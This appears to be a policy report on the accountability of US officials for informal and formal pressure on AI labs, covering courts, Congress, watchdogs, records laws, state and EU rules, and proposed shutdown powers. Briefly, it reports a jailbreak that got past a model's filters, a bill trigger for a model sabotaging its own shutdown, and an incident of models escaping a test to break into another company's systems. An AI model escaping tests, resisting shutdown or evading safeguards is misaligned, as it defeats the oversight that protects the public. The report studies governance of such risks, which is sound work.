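Voters could punish a President for a corrupt alliance with a favoured lab only if they learned about it and could tell who had decided what. That requires accountability, which Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines more narrowly than the common, loose sense of openness or good behaviour. Under his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

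The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens insists on a specific forum. Publishing a document is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. He also insists that consequences be possible, although someone other than the forum may impose them. An auditor, for example, can expose waste and leave the punishment to parliament.

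Officials usually explain a decision after making it, so accountability often fails to stop a bad one. But those who expect to explain themselves later have a reason to behave better now.

### How an informal deal breaks the chain

The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 had almost none of these features. Even who had decided to limit it was unclear. OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and called this a "short-term step", as Mayer Brown quoted at the time. The White House later described the decision as the company's own, so each could refer a customer's complaint to the other.

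Nobody had a duty to explain the decision either. The two White House offices that approached OpenAI issued no rule or order that they would have had to justify. OpenAI was accountable to its board and investors, but not to the customers who had to wait.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the export order against Anthropic, so at least its author was clear. But three days after he sent it, Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Commerce could have ended the speculation about its motives by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to fix and whether other labs' models were likely to have the same weakness.

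Officials can fairly reply that some explanations have to stay secret. The definition allows for that, because a forum can meet in private. The congressional intelligence committees hear classified evidence in closed sessions, and a judge can read secret documents alone. Accountability fails when no forum gets the explanation. Much of what outsiders learned about the June disputes came from reporters citing unnamed sources, and although reporters can embarrass officials, they have no power to make them answer.

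### What courts can review

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside final agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and the decision fixes someone's rights or duties or has some other legal effect. A phone call asking a lab to wait two weeks has no such effect, because it leaves the lab's rights unchanged. The Act does not cover a request from the President, because the Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under it.

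A lab could argue instead that the request was a disguised threat. Under the coercion cases, it would need evidence of the threat and would have to show that officials were suppressing speech. But a lab that has just complied to protect its relations with the government probably won't want to sue.

A licence requirement backed by criminal penalties is much easier to describe as final agency action, which courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. But Congress has exempted functions exercised under the export-control provisions in Title 50 of the U.S. Code from the Act's rules on public notice and court review. A challenger can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their authority. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the second argument a "Hail Mary pass", a term for a desperate long throw in American football.

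Congress had a serious reason for the exemption. If any exporter could get a judge to pause a licence requirement, the goods might leave the country before the case ended. The same risk existed in June, since a foreign hacker could have used Fable 5 during a pause. But the exemption also protects orders that officials issue carelessly or for bad reasons, and it still applies after an emergency has passed.

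The 2018 supply-chain law allows review only by the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic 205 days after the company received the Pentagon's letter. The exclusion stayed in force throughout that period.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic never challenged the June export order in court, but one of its customers did, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and used Fable 5 to build and run it. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly.

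On 23 June, eleven days after Lutnick's letter, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors would get ahead during the shutdown. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under export-control law, the 1977 emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act.

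Legion probably had a stronger claim to standing than most customers would. There was a written order, Anthropic had given it as the reason for the shutdown, and cancelling it would probably have brought the models back. A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would need to prove that OpenAI would otherwise have launched it sooner, and the government could cite the White House's denial as evidence against this.

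Legion would have had more trouble getting around the exemption for export controls. It could have tried to show that letting customers use a model is not an export, and therefore that Commerce had not been exercising its export powers. The court would then have had to answer the main legal question of the June dispute to decide whether the claim could proceed.

Commerce lifted the last controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

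If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that the case was moot because nothing remained for a court to fix. Judges differ in how readily they accept this argument. In June 2026, Judge Richard Leon declined to block a $1.8 billion fund from a settlement between President Trump and the Justice Department because the department had abandoned the plan, according to NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’ Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* (2026). But a Virginia judge hearing another challenge to the fund seemed unlikely to dismiss the case because she worried that officials might revive the fund in a different form, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*.

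The Supreme Court's rule makes it fairly hard for the government to end a lawsuit by reversing the action being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the FBI had put a man on the no-fly list and taken him off after he sued. The Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Commerce would have struggled to give a similar assurance in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export bureau, was telling Congress that he still had tools to limit the spread of models.

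A small company has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling that would mostly help others. Legion had its models back, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, so winning under it would not have compensated Legion for the lost weeks. Anthropic, the company that officials had targeted, had much more at stake, but it was negotiating with Commerce and did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked about the suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". The book distributor that officials targeted in *Bantam Books* also left the lawsuit to others.

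### Deference and the steel mills

Even when a case reaches a judgement, the result depends partly on which questions judges will decide for themselves. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is the agency's. A judge could therefore decide independently whether a chatbot's answer is an export. But most judges would give considerable weight to the government's view of how likely Chinese intelligence was to exploit Fable 5, because this is a prediction.

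In her ruling for Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials do not get "a blank check" to punish their critics just by citing national security (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, the appeals court in Washington accepted much more of the government's judgement.

The best-known limit on presidential seizure still comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. A trial judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed on 2 June by six votes to three. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks while the country was at war.

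Under Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which courts still use, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's wishes. A President who seized a lab's servers without statutory authority would probably lose in court, as Truman did. The June export order is harder to classify because Lutnick cited a statute, but it is unclear whether that statute covers remote use of a model. The House had voted in January to give Commerce clearer authority over remote access, but the Senate had not acted.

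The Supreme Court still enforces limits of this kind. In February 2026 it ruled that the 1977 emergency powers act did not authorise President Trump's sweeping tariffs, about a year after he imposed the first of them. AI labs release several generations of models in that time. *Youngstown* concerns only compulsion, so it doesn't apply when a President asks for a delay and the lab agrees.

### Congress

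Congressional committees can ask about the executive's requests to AI labs as well as its orders, and unlike courts, they can open an inquiry without an injured plaintiff. Export law also entitles the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee to see licensing information that the public can't.

The U.S. Code requires the President to notify two committees before changing the export regulations and to explain the reasons. The letter to Anthropic changed no regulation, so Commerce could say that it owed Congress no warning. But the law also requires the department to report to Congress by 31 December each year on export controls in the previous fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. The report must cover what officials did under section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited in June, and whether they controlled any critical technologies they identified.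 If this year's report doesn't mention Fable 5 and Mythos 5, committees can ask why.

A congressional committee can hold a hearing within weeks. Kessler, for example, testified about a month after the Anthropic letter. However, witnesses can answer vaguely, and the four House members who wrote to Lutnick could only ask him for documents. A subpoena makes such a request compulsory, but the minority party usually can't issue one.

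Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is slow, partly because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who defy it. House Democrats subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. Subpoenas against companies are easier to enforce. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the largest technology companies about the Biden administration's contacts with them. By July he was publishing internal Facebook emails about White House pressure. A committee investigating what Lutnick told Sam Altman may therefore get answers more easily by subpoenaing OpenAI than the Commerce Department.

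Congress can forbid agencies to spend money on a particular activity. This could stop a programme with staff and contracts, such as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but it is poorly suited to stopping phone calls, which cost almost nothing.

The annual defence bill is usually the best chance to change the law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Both parties want it to pass, so members attach other measures to it. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the 2018 defence bill, and the older of the two supply-chain powers that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also began in a defence bill. Congress could amend both the same way, for example by defining "adversary" in the supply-chain power or adding a requirement to the export control act for a report on every is-informed letter.

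**Pending bills.** Some bills introduced in 2025 would write parts of the informal system into law. One, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme. Another, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, would protect AI company employees who report dangers or violations of the law. These bills, and the remote access bill that the House has passed, will lapse unless both chambers pass them before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

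The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms will probably help investigations more than legislation. In any chamber where they hold the majority, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the subpoenas from January. The administration's AI task force is due to finish its 120-day period on 12 February, less than six weeks after the new Congress meets, so its work would be an obvious early subject of investigation.

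Democratic committee chairs will have a political interest in embarrassing the President, as Jordan had with Biden. Partisan investigators can still find genuine documents, but they may ignore equally improper requests from their own side. A law restricting the President's influence over labs would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill on 1 January 2021, but overrides are rare.

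### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within. They can read internal emails without going to court, demand documents from contractors, and report to both Congress and the agency head. The Commerce Department's inspector general could, for instance, check whether officials had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before the June order.

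The President can dismiss inspectors general, though the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so, including the one at the Defense Department. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. Their successors know that the President can remove them too. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, if he tells Congress.

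The office can still criticise powerful people. In spring 2025 two senators asked the Defense Department's watchdog to examine how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen. The report came out about eight months later, in December, and found that he had broken department policy and put the operation at risk. Hegseth, who had declined an interview, claimed he had been exonerated. He kept his job and faced no formal consequence.

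The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive for Congress, so the President cannot simply dismiss its head. It has the technical staff to study AI, as it showed in November when its investigators tested four chatbots. Its audits often take about a year, and agencies do not have to follow its recommendations.

The GAO also faces political pressure. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by almost half, but Congress left it roughly unchanged. Its head, Gene Dodaro, finished his 15-year term that December. The President nominates the next permanent head after a congressional commission recommends candidates, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. A President can therefore influence the office for 15 years with a single appointment.

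Companies can also complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) when they think an agency has treated them unfairly in a contract competition. The GAO usually decides within 100 days, which makes this the quickest independent review a rejected lab could get. But the 2018 supply-chain law bars such complaints against exclusions made under it, so Anthropic could not use this remedy.

### Public records

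Anyone can ask a federal agency for its documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to respond, but difficult requests often take months or years. The Act covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but not the President's closest advisers or the National Security Council. Under a separate law, the public generally can't request presidential records until five years after a President leaves office, which for Trump would be January 2034.

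Several exemptions cover the documents that would matter most:

- classified information, such as a National Security Agency test of a model's hacking ability
- trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a lab's launch plans or safety results
- internal advice and drafts, such as a memo weighing whether to restrict a model
- anything that another statute requires the agency to withhold

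Export licensing falls under the last of these. The confidentiality clause, which FindLaw reproduces, covers licence applications, the licences themselves and information from enforcement work. The Commerce Secretary must withhold all of it unless he decides that release is in the national interest. Outsiders who want to check his decisions therefore depend on him for much of the evidence.

Courts have read such protections broadly. In 1985 Richard Lessner asked Commerce for the names of companies and people with licences to export to the Soviet Union. Two years later, an appeals court ruled under an earlier law that even the names were exempt from disclosure, according to the opinion on Justia (1987). A requester who wanted the letters to Anthropic might do better by arguing that the clause covers what companies tell the government, not what the government orders them to do.

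There are fair reasons for most of this secrecy. Labs would share less with government testers if competitors could request the results, and a published list of model weaknesses would help attackers. But officials can use the same exemptions just as easily to hide embarrassing reasons for their decisions, and records laws can't reveal conversations that nobody wrote down.

Stock market rules require a little more disclosure. Anthropic became a listed company in November, so it must now tell investors every quarter about events that significantly affect its business. Another order to switch off its models would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI is still private and has no such duty.

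### California and New York

The two most important state laws on frontier models require labs to report to state officials. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

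New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar in many respects. From 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

California's SB 53 could expose some federal pressure indirectly. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so a lab that officials persuaded to weaken a safety threshold would have to give a reason. California can penalise materially false statements about how a lab follows its framework. But the lab could truthfully cite competition without mentioning the officials, and it is allowed to remove details to protect national security. A change to military contract terms might not affect the framework at all.

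The penalties are also small for the largest labs. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

States have no comparable power over federal officials. The Constitution prevents them from regulating the federal government's own operations, so California can ask OpenAI why it delayed a model but can't make the White House explain why it requested the delay. State attorneys general can challenge unlawful federal actions in court if their states have standing. The President also can't cancel the governance commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

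### Where federal pre-emption stands

Federal law can displace state law, a process called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium then tried and failed to add pre-emption to that year's defence bill.

President Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill pre-empting state laws that conflict with his policy, while leaving some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

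The order did not cancel SB 53 or any other state law, because a President cannot pre-empt a state law without authority from Congress. The Justice Department has to challenge state laws in court instead. It can argue that a state is burdening commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. It may do better by arguing that forcing a lab to publish its views on risk violates free speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation.

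The case for one national rule is reasonable, because a model works the same way in every state and fifty different reporting systems would take up safety staff's time. But to keep the same information public, Congress would have to replace the state duties with federal ones. If it removed the state duties without replacing them, labs would owe explanations mainly to an executive that can also ask them for favours.

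### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers over the same labs than any American state. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those of American companies that sell in Europe. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue continued for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

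Under the EU's AI Act, labs whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both companies.

The Commission could therefore learn how a lab tested a model and perhaps why it changed its safeguards. But it has to keep business secrets confidential, so Americans might never see what it found. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it largely doesn't cover the Pentagon's contracts. The Commission answers to European institutions rather than American voters, who may not want it judging their government's security decisions.

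The US government can also block a foreign evaluator's access to an American lab's models. The June export order stopped the UK's AI Security Institute from using Anthropic's models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Under a similar order, Anthropic could need an American licence to give European officials the access they demanded.

### How the forums compare

| Forum | Main power | Delay | Main weakness |
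|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Block or cancel an unlawful order | Days or weeks for a temporary ruling, months for a final one | Usually can't review a request, and a case may end when officials withdraw an order |
| Congress | Question officials, subpoena documents, limit spending, change the law | Weeks for a hearing, up to years for a contested subpoena or a new law | Needs a majority willing to act, and the President can veto bills |
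| Inspectors general | Read internal records and publish findings | About eight months in the Signal inquiry | The President can dismiss them, and they can't punish anyone |
| GAO | Audit agencies for Congress | Often about a year | Agencies can ignore its advice |
| Public-records requests | Force agencies to release documents | 20 working days in law, often months or years in practice | Broad exemptions, and no record of many calls |
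| California and New York | Make labs report and fine them | Between one and 15 days for an incident report | Can't make federal officials explain themselves |
| European Commission | Test, restrict and fine | Uncertain, because its powers date only from August 2026 | Can't examine US officials or most military uses |

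## Rules that would constrain executive influence

Most existing checks apply only after officials have acted, and few cover a request that a lab agrees to. Since the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, members of Congress and policy researchers have proposed rules that would apply earlier. Several would give officials clearer power over AI labs in return for limits on its use.

### A legal power to stop a dangerous model

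Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. In the same essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a fixable bug, how much notice a lab gets, and how it can appeal. Before suspending a model that the public already uses, officials would have to put their finding in writing. They would have to send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days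 unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Published criteria would make it harder for officials to invent a standard for a lab they dislike. They would also show foreign hackers roughly what worries the government, but hackers could probably guess most of it.

The proposed finding is too demanding in requiring "broad, ongoing harm", because officials could not stop a model that was about to help attackers until it had done so. A credible risk of serious harm would be a better test, as long as officials had to use the mildest measure likely to work.

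*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a range of measures. A lab might have to patch a narrow jailbreak and monitor for misuse. If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the lab might limit access and keep more detailed logs. Officials would save emergency orders for acute threats. Rasser would apply the same process to every developer, and any order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Delays currently hurt the lab much more than the officials who cause them, so the risk of a lapse would give officials a reason to hurry.

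In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) adds that before ordering a shutdown, officials should show that open-weight or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. If they do, a shutdown mostly sends users to models that no American official can switch off. This condition would also work against favouritism, because officials would have to test a lab's competitors before acting against that lab.

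**Court approval.** In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting a model's release, or customers' online access to it, would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts rarely allow these. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case, instead of leaving the cinema to sue.

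Congress could let officials stop a model at once but have the order expire within days unless a federal judge approves it. Surveillance law already has a similar rule, under which the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected spy and then has seven days to apply to a special court. That court has approved nearly all the applications it has received, partly because it usually hears only from the government, whereas a lab would be able to argue against the order.

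These limits would achieve little if the Commerce Department could still send a private export letter. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way the government could, on safety grounds, stop Americans or foreigners from using a model, and limit export law to chips and copies of a model's weights. A president could still bypass such a law. Congress made its 1978 surveillance law one of the exclusive legal means of wiretapping, but President George W. Bush secretly bypassed it after the September 2001 attacks.

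### What Congress has in front of it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to an emergency power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a lab to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. The lab would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. Delay would therefore favour the government, the opposite of what Rasser recommends. The Secretary would have to report to Congress but would face no deadline for doing so.

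The bill's sponsors cited the June shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, but a person using a jailbreak does not clearly fit any of the bill's triggers. The sponsors also cited an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

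The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on disclosure and outside audits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Senators are also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Most recently, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a plan for "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

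| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Shutdown orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying them | The department that gives the order also hears the first appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Public reports and licensed outside auditors | The Commerce Secretary appoints the regulator |
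| Senate draft, September | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Blocking unsafe releases | No published text when Stan reported it |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Safety rules and an emergency power | Legislative text still to come |

President Trump could defeat any of these proposals with a veto, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Supporters also disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. The Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some of them, while Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups urged senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further.

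A more basic objection is that officials will block models more often if they have a legal power to do so. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made the restricted models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Published criteria would address that complaint but also make blocking a model look routine. A legal power with published criteria is worth creating only if Congress closes the informal routes at the same time, because otherwise labs would face a new power on top of the old ones.

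### Can a regulator still be independent?

Rasser proposes a new AI security agency whose leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, so that a President could not easily replace them. The Supreme Court had largely ruled out that design three weeks earlier.

The law allowed President Trump to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for a reason such as neglect of duty. After he dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction violated the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, issued on 29 June 2026, overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

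Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by issuing binding rules or suing in the government's name. Ordering a lab to suspend a model would clearly count. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from dismissal because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI agency created in 2027 would not share.

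The best argument against an independent regulator is that voters could not hold its commissioners responsible, as they can a President, for wrongly shutting down a model or wrongly leaving a dangerous one online. However, to hold a President responsible, voters need to know what the President's officials did, and *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to require disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act does little to make its regulator independent of the executive. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the June order, would choose that person.

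Congress still has several other options:

- It could require a large majority of a commission to approve any order. Suppose a five-member commission had two members from the opposition party and needed four votes. The President could dismiss those two, but the commission would then be unable to act. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or paralyse it, which would be dangerous during a cyberattack.
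- It could protect the person who runs the tests but gives no orders. The Court did not decide how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, and one who only reports facts has a better chance than one who makes policy.
- It could create a testing office of its own. Roberts accepted that Congress may have independent agencies to help with its own work, as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports. But in 1986 the Court barred an official whom Congress could remove from carrying out budget cuts, so this office could probably publish its findings but not block a model.
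- It could rely on judges, who serve for life. *Slaughter* does not affect them.

Judicial approval is the most secure of these options. Judges know little about AI, but they can appoint their own experts and could use a report from a congressional testing office. Procedural rules are fairly safe too, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A President could dismiss the official who wrote an inconvenient finding, but the congressional committees would already have the finding.

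### The 12 June order under the proposed law

Suppose Congress had passed a law combining these ideas before June 2026. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would check the evidence, Commerce would issue the order, and a judge would review it. Some of the deadlines below come from Rasser and the Atlantic Council, and the rest are invented.

| Time | What happened | Under the proposed law |
|---|---|---|
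| Friday 12 June, 1:15 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Officials phone, then send written notice within an hour, with Amazon's findings and the published criterion they think the model meets |
| 2:45 p.m. | The 90 minutes end | Anthropic replies in writing and proposes a fix |
| 5:21 p.m. | A letter bars all foreign nationals from both models | Commerce orders the mildest measure it thinks will work, for up to 72 hours, and gives reasons |
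| Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Both models are offline | Four congressional committees have the written finding |
| Monday 15 June, 5:21 p.m. | Both models are still offline | The order lapses unless CAISI has confirmed the danger and compared other labs' models |
| Thursday 18 June | Both models are still offline | A judge approves, narrows or ends any remaining order |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the last controls after private talks | Any remaining order is still in force |
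| Sunday 12 July | No controls remain | The order expires unless officials renew it with new evidence |

CAISI would have to work through the weekend. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because testers would check one claim against results they already had, rather than evaluate the model from scratch. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. In this case, testers could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But CAISI had only about 30 staff and might not have been able to handle two emergencies in the same week.

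Choosing an interim measure would have been hard. Anthropic could have added a filter for requests to write attack code, but the bypass had just worked against some of its filters. Officials could have limited Fable 5 to business customers whose identity Anthropic had already checked. If they doubted this would work, they could have suspended the model for everyone until Monday.

If CAISI had confirmed that the bypass gave anyone the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that no other public model had them, the law would have protected people better than the export letter did. The letter restricted only foreigners, so even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could still have used the bypass. The law would also have let Anthropic's foreign researchers help with the repair and directed other labs to check for the same flaw.

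The written notice would have added little delay, since the real letter arrived four hours after the phone call. But more people would have learned about the bypass, including committee staff and a judge's clerks, and any of them might have leaked it. A cautious official might also have chosen too mild a measure and given attackers a weekend to use the model. In the worst case, CAISI would run out of time on Monday while the danger remained. A judge should therefore be able to grant one short extension, even though an innocent lab might then lose several more days.

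**If the threat was not real.** Anthropic later reported that other models could match Amazon's demonstration. If CAISI had confirmed this by Monday, the order would have ended after three days instead of 18. A lab would lose as many days to six such false alarms as Anthropic lost in June. Under a milder interim measure, most customers might not have noticed anything.

Under the proposed law, the government would have lost the bargaining power that helped it win Anthropic's promises of earlier access and misuse reports. Some of these commitments may improve safety, but Commerce would have to ask for them separately or persuade Congress to require them from every lab.

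Officials would also have had an embarrassing finding on record within three days. They might hesitate before acting on the next warning, or pressure CAISI, whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. To guard against such pressure, the judge should see the test results as well as CAISI's conclusions.

### A log of requests

A law that covered only orders would not have applied to the limited release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request. Congress could require officials to log such requests. In 2023 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who objected to the Biden administration's contacts with social media platforms, proposed requiring agencies to publish regular reports on those communications. The same rule could cover agencies' communications with AI labs.

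An official who asked a lab to delay a release, choose its customers or change its model's answers would have to record the request and the reason within a day. The entry would also list any decision the lab was waiting for from the same department, such as an export licence. The public would see the entry after 30 days. If it contained secrets, the intelligence committees would get it at once and the public would get it after a longer fixed period. People who lobby the Federal Communications Commission already follow a similar rule, and generally have two working days to file a summary of a private meeting with its decision-makers.

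A log would make it much harder for the White House to describe a delay as entirely the company's choice. Officials could evade it by phoning and recording nothing, so labs should keep their own records for investigators to compare. A log could also discourage useful conversations. The duty to log should therefore cover only requests about releases, customers and answers, so that an engineer at CAISI who spots a bug can tell a lab without filling in a form.

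Congressional committees should hear about a significant request when the lab does, or within the 48 hours that the Atlantic Council proposes for orders. Presidents must already report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. The notice has to reach senior members of both parties, because a committee chair from the President's party may prefer to ignore it. Leaks are a risk, but the President can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and the same exception could apply here.

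### Contract penalties and private interests

Congress could stop officials from punishing a supplier over contract terms by writing Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent in the Anthropic case into the 2018 supply-chain law. To treat a supplier as a supply-chain risk, officials would need evidence of deception or sabotage, not just an openly stated restriction in its licence. The Defense Department could still refuse to buy the product and forbid contractors to build it into military systems, but it could not interfere with the contractors' unrelated business.

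The department is concerned that a model might refuse instructions in combat. That is a good reason to keep such a model out of a weapon, and the change would allow the department to do that. Officials could still get around the rule by writing technical requirements that only one lab fails to meet, so they should have to explain any requirement that excludes a single supplier.

Rasser also proposes conflict-of-interest rules for the new agency's staff, waiting periods before they can join the industry, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. Congress could extend the conflict-of-interest rules to anyone who signs an order against a lab. These officials would publish the value of their own and their close family's investments in AI companies, and step aside if the order could affect those investments. Some experts would turn down government jobs as a result.

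Recusal would not work for the President because nobody else holds the office's powers. Disclosure is the realistic option. Companies that report a rival should also disclose their interests. Amazon had money invested in Anthropic but also sells its own models, and a judge reviewing the June order should have been told both facts.

### What labs could do

Board approval and written records of government demands would help directors, but the public would learn about the demands only if labs published them. Google has reported government requests for user data and content removal since 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on requests for user data.

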